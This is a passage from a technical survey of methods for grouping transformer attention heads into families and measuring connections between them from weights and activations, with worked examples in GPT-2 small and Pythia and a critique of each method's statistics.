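The descriptions above depend on the text the researcher chose. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (2026) contrasts them with weight-based descriptions, which don't depend on any specific input.

A simple description of this kind is the spectrum of $W_{QK}$, the list of its singular values. In GPT-2 small, a researcher can compute the non-zero values from a 64 × 64 matrix without forming the full 768 × 768 product. The researcher rescales the values, makes a histogram for each head, and clusters the histograms with k-means, which looks for $k$ centres and assigns each head to the nearest one.

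The spectrum shows how many directions a head's QK circuit uses and how strongly, but not which ones. For any rotations $U$ and $V$, $U W_{QK} V^\top$ has the same singular values as $W_{QK}$, although it can compare different information. An induction head and a previous-token head could in principle have identical spectra. Groups formed by clustering spectra therefore need separate evidence that they correspond to functions.

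Heads can also be grouped by how they develop during training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this for a two-layer model with eight heads in each layer and no MLPs. (This is a different Wang from the one in the indirect-object work.) Their measure is roughly how much the model's loss rises when small random changes are made to one head's weights:

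$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average loss after the changes} - \text{loss before}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of text samples and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how much the loss limits the changes. A high value of the measure means that the head's weights have to be fairly precise, which Wang, Hoogland and colleagues interpret as complexity. They computed the measure at many checkpoints, once on general text and once on code, and clustered the resulting curves separately in each layer.

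In the second layer, all four clustering algorithms separated the two induction heads from the rest. With more clusters, the other heads split into pairs. One pair specialised in matching brackets, but the split between two other pairs had no obvious meaning. The clusters in the first layer were less clear. With two clusters, the current-token head and both previous-token heads shared a group with a head of another type. Which head separated next depended on the algorithm.

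These results are encouraging for such a small model, since the measure uses no information about where a head attends. But heads that develop together don't necessarily do the same thing, and the method needs checkpoints from throughout training.

### Clustering by co-activation

Xu adapted a method for grouping the features of sparse autoencoders to attention heads. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on $N$ texts and record every head's attention weights from one chosen position in each. Xu used 2,000 texts of 256 tokens.
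2. For each text and head, keep only the largest attention weight. This measures how concentrated the head's attention is.
3. Find each head's median over all the texts. Replace values above the median with +1 and the rest with −1.
4. For each head, fit a logistic regression that predicts its ±1 values from those of all the other heads. Half of each regression coefficient is the estimated Ising coupling between the two heads.
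5. Each pair of heads now has two estimates, one from each head's regression. Average them, and set every head's coupling with itself to zero.
6. Take the absolute values of the couplings and apply spectral clustering for 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 clusters. Spectral clustering treats the couplings as the strengths of links in a graph, uses the graph's eigenvectors to place strongly linked heads close together, and then runs k-means on their positions.
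7. Keep the number of clusters that agrees best with the heads' functional labels.

Step 2 avoids specifying a target position, but it also discards information about where the head attends. Two heads can both be +1 on a text while attending to entirely different tokens. Because of the attention sink, a head with nothing to retrieve may also put 95% of its attention on the first token, but only 60% on its real target when there is one. Its value would then be +1 when it is idle and −1 when it is working. Xu considered using the size of each head's output instead, which reflects a head's function more closely but is harder to extract.

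The median split in step 3 assigns every head +1 on about half of the texts, so clusters can't arise just because some heads are concentrated more often than others. But it also discards the size of the variation. A previous-token head whose largest weight varies between 0.990 and 0.999 gets as many +1s and −1s as one whose largest weight varies between 0.1 and 0.9.

### What the Ising model adds

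The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets, where each atom points up or down and influences others. For heads with values $s_a = \pm 1$, it gives each combination of values the probability

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_a h_a s_a + \sum_{a<b} J_{ab}\, s_a s_b\Big)$$

The term $h_a$ is head $a$'s own tendency to be +1, and the coupling $J_{ab}$ is the tendency of heads $a$ and $b$ to agree when all other heads are held fixed. A negative coupling means they tend to disagree. The model is meant to distinguish direct associations from indirect ones.

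Suppose there are three heads, A, B and C, and 2,000 texts with these results:

| Values on a text | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 1,620 |
| Only A differs | 180 |
| Only C differs | 180 |
| Only B differs | 20 |

Each row has a positive sign for half of the texts and a negative sign for the other half. A and B agree on 90% of the texts, as do B and C. A and C agree on 82%, so a simple correlation (0.64) would link them strongly.

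We can now predict A from B and C. When B and C are both +1, A is +1 on 810 texts and −1 on 90, so the odds are 9 to 1. When B is +1 and C is −1, A is +1 on 90 texts and −1 on 10, so the odds are again 9 to 1. Once we know B, knowing C doesn't improve our prediction of A. The regression coefficient for B is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, so $J_{AB} \approx 1.10$, while $J_{AC} = 0$. By symmetry, $J_{BC}$ is also about 1.10.

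This only works if B is in the data. If B were an MLP, or some property of the text that affects both heads, the regression would contain only A and C and give them a coupling of about 0.76. A non-zero coupling therefore doesn't show that one head affects the other. Couplings also have no direction, so they can't show which head reads from which. Because step 6 takes absolute values, two heads with exactly opposite behaviour count as strongly linked.

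In practice, the Ising model may not be worth the extra effort. Xu found that mutual information, which measures how much one head's value tells us about another's without holding the other heads fixed, agreed with the labels about twice as well as the Ising model did in the two dense models. In the three-head example, mutual information would link A and C, at 0.32 bits compared with 0.53 for A and B. Xu kept the Ising model to allow comparison with the earlier work on features, and suggests that the median split may have removed the kind of background activity that the Ising model is good at correcting for.

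### How well the clusters match the labels

Xu measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index. It looks at every pair of heads and asks whether two groupings both put them together. Suppose $n_{ij}$ heads have label $i$ and are in cluster $j$, $a_i$ heads have label $i$, $b_j$ heads are in cluster $j$, and there are $n$ heads in all. With $S = \sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}$, $A = \sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}$ and $B = \sum_j \binom{b_j}{2}$, the index is

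$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{AB}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

$S$ is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, and $E$ is the number we would expect by chance for groups of these sizes. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

For example, if 20 heads form two families of ten, and each of two clusters contains eight heads from one family and two from the other, then $S = 58$, $A = B = 90$ and $E \approx 42.6$, so the index is 0.32. If the split were seven and three, the index would be 0.11.

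| Model | Synthetic induction text | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 0.183 | 0.199 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.202 | 0.350 |
| OLMoE | 0.193 | 0.006 |

OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of the 64 MLPs ("experts") in each layer. The values for the dense models are comparable to sorting 75–80% of heads correctly in the two-family example, where guessing would get half right. This suggests that co-activation contains some information about function, but using these clusters as families would misplace many heads. For OLMoE on natural text, the clusters match the labels no better than random groups do.

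Clusters can be good even when the index is modest. If a clustering splits each of two ten-head families into two clusters of five, no cluster mixes the families, but the index is only 0.46. The labels are also imperfect, since they record only where heads attend on one set of texts, and many heads do several things. The index also depends on whether unlabeled heads are left out or treated as one large family, so researchers should report which they chose.

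More worryingly, when Xu clustered the same model on synthetic and on natural text, the adjusted Rand index between the two sets of clusters was between 0.00 and 0.15. They resembled each other less than most of them resembled the labels. Co-activation clusters therefore describe a model on a particular kind of text, and researchers should form them on text where the behaviour of interest occurs.

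### Choosing the number of clusters

Xu tried five numbers of clusters and kept the one whose clusters agreed best with the labels. This is circular if the agreement is then used as evidence that clustering recovers the labels. The best of five agreement scores will tend to be too high, even if none of the clusterings is informative. Xu discloses this use of the labels and notes that they don't affect how the clusters form at a given number. But the procedure favours clusterings that resemble known families, which weakens the claim that it finds groups without prior knowledge of them.

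The labels enter again when Xu chooses which cluster $C$ to test. The choice maximises

$$\text{purity}(C) \times \text{isolation}(C) \times \frac{\min(|C|,\, k_{\max})}{k_{\max}}$$

Purity is the share of a cluster's labelled heads that have the cluster's most common label. Isolation is the average absolute coupling inside the cluster divided by the average between the cluster and other heads. The largest cluster size wanted is $k_{\max}$. Purity ignores unlabelled heads, so it can be meaningless. The cluster chosen for Pythia 1B on natural text has nine heads, only one of which is labelled, so its purity is automatically 100%. On synthetic text, the chosen cluster has 25 heads in seven layers. It includes 10 of the model's 13 previous-token heads, but its isolation is only 1.45, so the couplings barely separate it from the other heads.

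Other methods avoid the labels but have their own problems. With a fixed cut, such as the one Pinier and colleagues use, the data determine the number of clusters, but someone has to choose the cut. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues chose by eye, after standard measures of cluster quality proved unhelpful with only eight curves per layer. They recommend comparing several algorithms and taking a majority vote.

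A reasonable approach for larger models is to split the texts into two halves, cluster the heads separately on each half, and choose the number of clusters for which the two results agree best. This leaves the labels available as an independent check. A researcher who wants to use labels to choose the number of clusters can do so with half of the labelled heads and measure agreement on the other half.

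All the grouping methods described here assign each head to exactly one cluster, so they can't show when a head does several jobs, as the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does. A researcher should therefore check a head's other scores as well as its cluster before excluding it from a circuit.

### The random-partition null

Xu thought the clustering might fail on OLMoE because the model uses different experts for different texts, and heads that are active together on one kind of text may not be on another. To test this, Xu represented each text with 1,024 numbers measuring how strongly the model favoured each expert in each layer, used k-means to divide the texts into four groups, and repeated the co-activation clustering within each group.

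| Texts in the group | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| 637 | 0.191 |
| 541 | 0.083 |
| 414 | 0.008 |
| 408 | 0.018 |

The best group reaches about the same value as OLMo 1B. This group also has the least variation in the choice of experts within a layer, and the model predicts its texts much better than the other texts (a loss of 4.20 compared with 7.65). This fits the explanation based on experts.

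But keeping the best of four results raises the value even if the groups are arbitrary. To measure this effect, Xu divided the same texts into four groups at random, ignoring the experts, and recorded the best value each time. Over ten repetitions of this random-partition null, the average was 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035 and a maximum of 0.151. Comparing 0.191 with the original 0.006 would therefore be misleading, because random division alone produces values far above 0.006.

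Xu reports that 0.191 is 3.05 standard deviations above the null and that none of the ten random divisions reached it. The result is suggestive, but I would give it less weight than those figures imply.

With ten repetitions, the lowest p-value this kind of test can give is about 1 in 11. The random groups also had about 500 texts each, while the best real group had 637. Group size matters because each regression estimates a coefficient for each of the 255 other heads, so the smallest groups have fewer than two texts per coefficient. The two largest groups also have the two highest values. A better null would shuffle the texts between groups several hundred times, keeping the group sizes at 637, 541, 414 and 408.

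Even if the signal in the best group is real, it is little evidence about the cluster that Xu selected from that group for ablation. That cluster has 22 heads in eight layers, and only two of the heads have a label, so the agreement with the labels must come almost entirely from other heads.

### A null that holds the layer fixed

A random-partition null tests whether the division of the texts matters, but not whether the clusters reflect anything more than depth. Heads in the same layer read the same input, and some labels are much more common in certain layers, so a clustering that simply separated early heads from late ones could agree with the labels fairly well. The clusters Xu selected in the dense models make this a serious possibility. In OLMo 1B, they lie entirely in the first layer on synthetic text and in the first two layers on natural text. In Pythia 1B, they lie in the first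 four layers on natural text.

To check whether the clusters match the labels beyond what layer alone explains, a researcher can keep the clusters fixed, shuffle the labels among the heads within each layer many times, and compare the original adjusted Rand index with the shuffled ones. If the number of clusters was chosen for its agreement with the labels, it has to be chosen again after each shuffle. Suppose that all ten heads in one layer are self heads, all ten in the next are first-token heads, and the clusters match the layers. The index is 1 before and after every shuffle, so the clusters add no information beyond the layer. Xu doesn't report a comparison of this kind.

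Isolation needs the same correction. For the five-head cluster in the first layer of OLMo 1B, the average coupling is 0.336 inside the cluster and 0.058 outside it, a ratio of 5.8. But most of the heads outside it are in other layers, so the ratio should be judged by how often five random heads from the first layer would have one as high.

A family that fails this test may still be real, because its function may be confined to one layer, and shuffling within that layer can't then distinguish the function from the depth. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues removed the effect of depth by clustering each layer separately. This method can't group heads from different layers, such as the induction heads in layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 small, so the researcher has to match the families across layers afterwards.

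## Measuring connections between heads from the weights

After grouping heads into families, the researcher looks for connections between heads. The quickest way is to use the model's weights, without running the model on any text. A head's matrices determine which directions of the residual stream it reads from and writes to, so the researcher can compare what each earlier head writes with what each later head reads.

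### The coupling coefficient

Suppose an earlier head writes $W_{OV}u$ to the stream, where $u$ is the attention-weighted average of its input. If this output is part of $x_j$ in a later head's attention score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, it contributes $x_i^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}u$, which is K-composition. If it is part of $x_i$, it contributes $(W_{OV}u)^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, which is Q-composition. In V-composition, the output passes through the later head's own OV circuit. Each type of link therefore depends on the product of a reading matrix $R$ and a writing matrix $W$:

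| Connection | $R$, from the later head | $W$, from the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | $W_{QK}$ | $W_{OV}$ |
| Q-composition | $W_{QK}^\top$ | $W_{OV}$ |
| V-composition | $W_{OV}$ | $W_{OV}$ |

Wang measures the size of this product with the coupling coefficient:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Because of the division, scaling all of a head's weights leaves $C$ unchanged. For two heads, $C$ is the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021, but the formula also works for other components, such as single neurons.

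The square of $C$ is easier to interpret. Singular value decomposition splits $R$ into perpendicular input directions and $W$ into perpendicular output directions. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's squared weight on its direction $k$, let $q_\ell$ be the share of the writer's squared weight on its direction $\ell$, and let $\theta_{k\ell}$ be the angle between the two. Then

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

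The shares on each side add up to one, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. For example, a reader might have 80% of its squared weight on one direction and 20% on another, while a writer writes in only one direction. If the writer's direction matches the reader's first, $C^2 = 0.8$ and $C \approx 0.89$. If it matches the second, $C^2 = 0.2$ and $C \approx 0.45$.

$C$ can reach 1 only if both heads use a single direction, so it doesn't measure the fraction of the writer's output that the reader picks up. If a reader spreads its squared weight evenly over 64 directions, every $p_k$ is 1/64 and $C$ can't exceed 0.125, even if the writer's whole output lies within those directions. A small $C$ may therefore indicate a fairly strong connection.

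The measure of K-composition uses $W_{QK}$ rather than $W_K$ alone because a key affects attention only if some query matches it. If no query can match a key direction, $W_{QK}$ has no weight on that direction, even if $W_K$ has a lot.

In practice, nobody needs to multiply 768 × 768 matrices. For K-composition, let $X = W_K W_O$, with $W_K$ from the later head and $W_O$ from the earlier one. Wang shows that

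$$C^2 = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(X^\top g_Q\,X\,g_V)}{\operatorname{tr}(g_Q\,g_K)\,\operatorname{tr}(g_O\,g_V)}$$

where $g_Q = W_Q W_Q^\top$ and $g_K = W_K W_K^\top$ come from the later head, and $g_V = W_V W_V^\top$ and $g_O = W_O^\top W_O$ from the earlier one. Every matrix in the formula is 64 × 64. On one consumer graphics card, Wang's code scores all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small in 0.1 seconds, and all pairs in Pythia 6.9B in 14 seconds.

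### Chance level and the census of head pairs

To say whether a value of $C$ is high, we need to know what unrelated heads would score. Wang's baseline keeps both heads' singular values but rotates one of them at random relative to the other. The average of $C^2$ is then exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. For GPT-2 small this is 1/768, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036. The average is the same for any singular values, but the spread around it isn't:

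$$\operatorname{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac1d\Big)$$

The more evenly two heads spread their weight over many directions, the less $C^2$ varies by chance. Wang divides the distance of $C^2$ from $1/d$ by the standard deviation of this chance variation to get a z-score for each pair of heads.

The census covers every pair of an earlier and a later head in seven models. The table covers four of those models and a model of GPT-2's shape with random weights. It gives the percentage of pairs at least two standard deviations above chance, then the percentage at least two below.

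| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

Averaged over the three types of composition, between 70% and 89% of the head pairs in each model are far above or far below chance. A pair far below chance uses directions that are closer to perpendicular than random ones would be. Pairs above chance appear earlier in training than pairs below it. In Pythia 160M, 61% of K-composition pairs were above chance after 1,000 steps and none were below, but by the end of training 27% were below. In all seven models, more V-composition pairs are below chance than above it, and Wang has no explanation for this.

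These results are interesting as a description of trained models, but they make chance useless as a cut-off for choosing connections. In GPT-2 small, a graph of every link at least two standard deviations above chance would include 47% of all candidate links.

One reason is that the chance distribution is very narrow. Wang gives the example of heads 4.7 and 8.10 in GPT-2 small, whose link scores 15.7 standard deviations above chance. For the same pair, perpendicular directions would score −36, so one standard deviation is only 1/36 of the average. The pair's $C$ must therefore be about 0.043, compared with 0.036 for random directions. The difference is certainly real but small, and it doesn't suggest that these two heads have a special relationship. Training gives the whole residual stream a structure that random rotation lacks, and two heads can score well above chance just because both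 use directions that many other heads use.

### Selecting edges among similar pairs

Wang instead asks which pairs are unusual compared with other trained pairs of the same kind. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Put each candidate link in a group with all others of the same type of composition and the same number of layers between writer and reader. GPT-2 small has 11 possible distances and therefore 33 groups.
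2. In each group, find the median of $C$ and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from that median.
3. Convert each $C$ to a robust z-score, $z = (C - \text{median})/(1.4826 \times \text{MAD})$. The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the values follow a normal distribution.
4. Convert each z-score to a p-value, the probability of a value at least as high under a normal distribution.
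5. For each type of composition, sort the $m$ p-values and find the largest rank $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$. Keep the $k$ links with the smallest p-values. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected links, at or below 5%.

Suppose a link has a $C$ of 0.060. In a group with a median of 0.040 and a MAD of 0.004, its z-score is 3.4, which is above the thresholds of 2.8–3.2 that Wang reports for GPT-2 small. In a group with a median of 0.045 and a MAD of 0.006, its z-score is 1.7, so the procedure rejects it.

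In GPT-2 small, this selects 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links, or 3.7%. When Wang used ordinary means and standard deviations instead of medians, the strongest links inflated the standard deviations so much that 61% of the selected links disappeared.

A false positive in this procedure is a link that belongs to the ordinary bulk of its group, so the 5% rate doesn't mean that the model uses 95% of the selected links. The rate also depends on the bulk being roughly normal, since a longer upper tail would produce extra links. The procedure selects about 7.6% of candidates in Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, twice the share in GPT-2 small. Larger models may have more specific connections, or their scores may just have longer tails, and the procedure can't distinguish between the two.

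In GPT-2 small, about 6% of head pairs up to five layers apart have at least one selected link, compared with 11–14% of pairs seven or more layers apart. Wang concludes that communication between heads is long-range. But each link is compared only with others at the same distance, so the figures show that distant pairs include more outliers for their group, not that distant links are stronger than close ones.

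The best evidence that the selection finds real connections is that, for each of the five induction heads Wang tested, the previous-token head 4.11 has the highest K-composition score of all possible writers. Wang also looks for communities in the resulting graph, but the links alone are useful as a shortlist for testing.

### Splitting a head into low-rank parts

Merullo and colleagues had less success with the ordinary composition score, which wasn't reliably higher for pairs of heads that communicate in the indirect-object circuit than for random heads. They suspected that two heads might communicate through only one or two of the 64 directions available to them, and that the other directions obscured the signal.

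To check, they used singular value decomposition to write a head's OV circuit as a sum of 64 matrices of rank one:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{\ell} s_\ell\, a_\ell\, b_\ell^\top$$

Each part, or component, reads along one direction $b_\ell$ and writes along one direction $a_\ell$, with strength $s_\ell$. They then computed the composition score of each component separately. The formula for $C^2$ makes it clear why this can help. If $C_\ell$ is the score of component $\ell$ alone, the score of the whole head is

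$$C^2 = \sum_\ell q_\ell\, C_\ell^2$$

Averaging over a head's components can hide a strong connection through just one of them. If one component has 1/64 of the head's squared weight and a score of 0.32, and the other 63 score at chance, the whole head scores only 0.054.

The decomposition worked very well for the S-inhibition heads. Component 2 of head 8.6 (written 8.6.2, counting from zero) had a score with name mover 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for the head's components. The highest of 64 random values would typically be a little over two standard deviations above average. Each of the other three S-inhibition heads also had one component that stood out. The duplicate-token head 3.0 had two that stood out in V-composition with the S-inhibition heads.

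Merullo and colleagues looked for the heads that write into component 7.9.6 and the heads that read from it. Many heads in the indirect-object circuit stood out, although they had been hard to see in the scores for whole heads. This is a good result for a method that doesn't run the model, but they already knew from earlier work that 7.9 was an S-inhibition head, and they judged by eye how clearly the circuit's heads stood out. Someone who applied the method to every component of every head would have many more candidates and would need to correct for choosing the highest scores.

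The decomposition failed for K-composition, with no component standing out between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. This is roughly what we'd expect if the width of a channel depends on what it carries. An S-inhibition head mostly has to indicate one of two positions, which needs only one direction, while a previous-token head has to pass on the identity of any token, which needs many. This would also explain why Wang found the link from 4.11 to the induction heads using whole matrices. The two methods probably suit different kinds of connection, so it makes sense to compute both.

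### Interventions on the low-rank channels

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the components mattered by setting one singular value of a head to zero and measuring how much more name mover 9.9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the best-scoring component usually reduced this difference by 7–14%, but had little effect for head 7.3. When they kept only the best-scoring component in each S-inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04, so the directions in which these heads write most strongly are not the ones that matter for this task.

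They also replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a fixed vector along the direction of component 8.10.1. Depending on which way the vector pointed, head 9.9 attended less to either the first or the second name in the sentence. Because the vector was the same for every sentence, it couldn't contain information about the names. This supports the earlier finding that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on a position.

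Intervening on a few directions can be misleading because it may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To address this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the values along the inhibition channel between pairs of nearly identical sentences. This reduced the logit difference between the two names by 97.5%, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

The same channel affects other tasks. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and tested whether it would name the missing one. They raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86% by setting one component in each of three S-inhibition heads according to the position of the correct answer. Because the researchers supplied that position, the result doesn't show that the model could improve this way by itself. It does suggest that the channel points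 to items in a list in general, not only to names.

### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose a different solution. They argue that the composition score lets a few directions with large singular values dominate, and therefore ignore the singular values altogether. An earlier head's $W_O$ can write to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and a later head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ reads from another. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the projection kernel is

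$$PK = \lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The kernel is 64 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones, and 10 for subspaces that share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular. For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, it averages $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

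For the example reader with 80% and 20% of its weight on two directions, the projection kernel would treat both directions the same. This helps if singular values mostly reflect arbitrary scaling, but hurts if they reflect how much the head relies on a direction. Wang objects that discarding the singular values loses information. We can't settle this from the definitions, so it makes sense to compare the measures on a known circuit.

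Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small and checked whether the highest-ranking pairs contained heads with labels from the indirect-object circuit. They added more previous-token and induction heads to the original list, for a total of 36 labelled heads. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if all labelled heads come first. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general measures of similarity between matrices. The simple composition score applies the formula for $C$ to single weight matrices, such as $W_K$ and $W_O$, instead of the QK and OV products.

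| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |
| Simple composition score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

A quarter of the heads have labels, so a random ranking would score about 0.25. On average, the composition score is barely better than a random ranking, while the projection kernel is clearly better for queries and keys. The kernel also had the best average in two other small models, with 0.268 against 0.141 for the composition score in BLOOM-560M, and 0.251 against 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

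However, this test measures whether a method finds the right heads, not the right connections. A pair of labelled heads counts in a method's favour even if they never communicate in the circuit. The individual links are more informative. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the 20 strongest links for queries included those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and to backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6, all of which fit the circuit. The 20 strongest for keys included links from previous-token heads to induction heads.

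Only one of the 20 strongest value links joined two labelled heads, and the link from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads was not among the 20. Merullo and colleagues found that this link uses two components, so a measure that counts all 64 directions equally could easily miss it.

The projection kernel and the composition score agree quite well over all pairs, with rank correlations of 0.84–0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop is a side effect of selecting pairs that score highly on at least one measure, but the two methods still disagree most about the strongest links, which are the ones a researcher would use.

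The kernel also helps identify hubs, which are heads with strong links to many later heads. One is head 4.7 in GPT-2 small, which Yamagiwa and colleagues found mostly attends to its own position. Such a head could pass information to later layers, but the residual stream already does that, so its purpose is unclear. Previous-token head 4.11 also scores highly with the keys of many later heads, so its ranking first among the writers to all five induction heads is somewhat weaker evidence of a specific connection to them than it seems.

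### Normalisation

GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each head reads it. At each position it subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number from a list $\gamma$, and adds a constant. Three of these steps don't depend on the text, so Wang includes them in the weights before computing any scores. Each reading matrix $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ becomes

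$$\widetilde W = W\,\operatorname{diag}(\gamma)\Big(I - \frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big)$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and the added constant goes into the head's bias, which the scores ignore.

The division by $\sigma(x)$ depends on the text, so it can't go into the weights. At one position, it scales everything a head reads by the same amount, so it doesn't change which writers are strongest for that head. But it makes the absolute strength of a link vary from text to text, and this uncertainty grows along a chain of links.

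Yamagiwa and colleagues mostly leave normalisation out. They also report that composition scores change substantially when the weights are first simplified in ways that don't affect the model's output. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the weights were prepared in the same way.

### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds a position embedding to the stream, but many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. The attention score becomes

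$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top\, T_{i-j}\, W_K\, x_j$$

where $T_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. There is now a different QK matrix for every distance. Merullo and colleagues consider this a barrier to computing Q- and K-composition scores in such models.

Wang computes these scores for the Pythia models, which use rotary encoding, but the formula for $C$ omits the rotation. It uses $W_Q^\top W_K$, which is the correct matrix only when a token attends to itself. The K- and Q-composition figures for Pythia in the census are therefore harder to interpret than those for GPT-2, especially for heads whose attention depends on distance. The V-composition figures are unaffected, because the encoding doesn't rotate values.

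Merullo and colleagues suggest using $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately, although they didn't try it. The rotation takes place inside the head's own 64-dimensional space, so it doesn't change which directions of the stream $W_K$ reads from. The projection kernel and the simple composition score are therefore the same with or without the rotation. However, neither measure shows whether any query would match what the key contains.

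For keys, the simple composition score did better than the full one in both Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.379 compared with 0.275) and BLOOM-560M (0.261 compared with 0.157). The gap is the same in both models, but only Qwen2 uses rotary position encoding, so rotation probably isn't the main reason for it.

Qwen2, like many recent models, also has groups of heads that share keys and values. The projection kernel gives every head in such a group the same score for links to its keys, so a researcher can identify the group but not the head within it. All of the models in these comparisons have fewer than seven billion parameters and are old by current standards, so it's uncertain how well any of these measures would work on a frontier model.

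### MLP layers in between

The score $C$ between two heads covers only the direct route through the residual stream. If an MLP reads the first head's output and writes a transformed version in a new direction that the second head reads, the second head can depend on the first even when $C$ is at or below chance. $C$ can also be above chance without this dependence, if an MLP cancels the first head's output before the second head reads it.

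Wang's map includes the MLPs by treating every neuron as a component with one reading direction and one writing direction. For two neurons, $C$ is the absolute cosine similarity between the first neuron's writing direction and the second's reading direction. GPT-2 small has about 623 million such pairs. About 14 of them would have a $C$ of at least 0.2 by chance, but Wang found 140,927.

A researcher could therefore look for routes from one head through a neuron to another head. However, a neuron's output is a nonlinear function of all its inputs. If other components keep the neuron inactive, a strong link on either side of it has no effect, so we can't find the route's strength by multiplying the scores along it.

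Leaving out the MLPs seems fairly harmless for induction. Four of the five induction heads in GPT-2 small are among the three heads in their layer with the weakest links from neurons. Wang ablated the 1,000 neurons with the strongest links to these heads, 2.7% of the total, and this removed 19.5% of the model's improvement when a random sequence repeats. Ablating random sets of neurons from the same layers removed 0.1%. Many neurons each contribute a little. Tasks such as recalling facts probably depend much more on the MLPs, so scores between heads alone could miss most of the path.

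### Channels that the model doesn't use

Even a perfect measure of this kind would find only the channels that the weights make possible. As Yamagiwa and colleagues point out, the Frobenius norm describes how strongly a matrix responds, on average, to inputs equally likely to point in any direction. Real activity in a transformer is concentrated in certain directions. A pair of heads can therefore have a high $C$ because of directions that rarely occur in practice, or a low $C$ even though the writer's actual output lies mostly in the few directions the reader uses.

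The weights also don't show which positions a head will attend to. For example, the scores between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers are the same whether or not the text repeats a name.

Head 8.3 in GPT-2 small illustrates the difference. Merullo and colleagues searched for components with strong links to the queries of name mover 9.9, and 8.3.0 had the highest score. But removing it changed 9.9's preference for "Mary" by less than 0.01. The head seems to do something else, since after a verb such as "eating" it put about 35% of its attention on an earlier noun that fits the verb and about 5% on one that doesn't. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the head directs 9.9 towards relevant words, so they added a large multiple of the component's output direction to the residual stream on ordinary text. On average, 9.9's attention to the word that 8.3 attended to rose from 9% to 12%,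 but the effect varied a lot between examples.

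## Measuring connections between heads by running the model

The weights show which heads could pass information to each other, but a researcher has to run the model to find out which heads do so on a particular text. The researcher can change a head's output and check whether anything later in the model changes, or leave the run unchanged and split each head's input into contributions from earlier heads. Only the first method, an intervention, can show that a connection matters, but it usually takes far more compute.

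### Path patching

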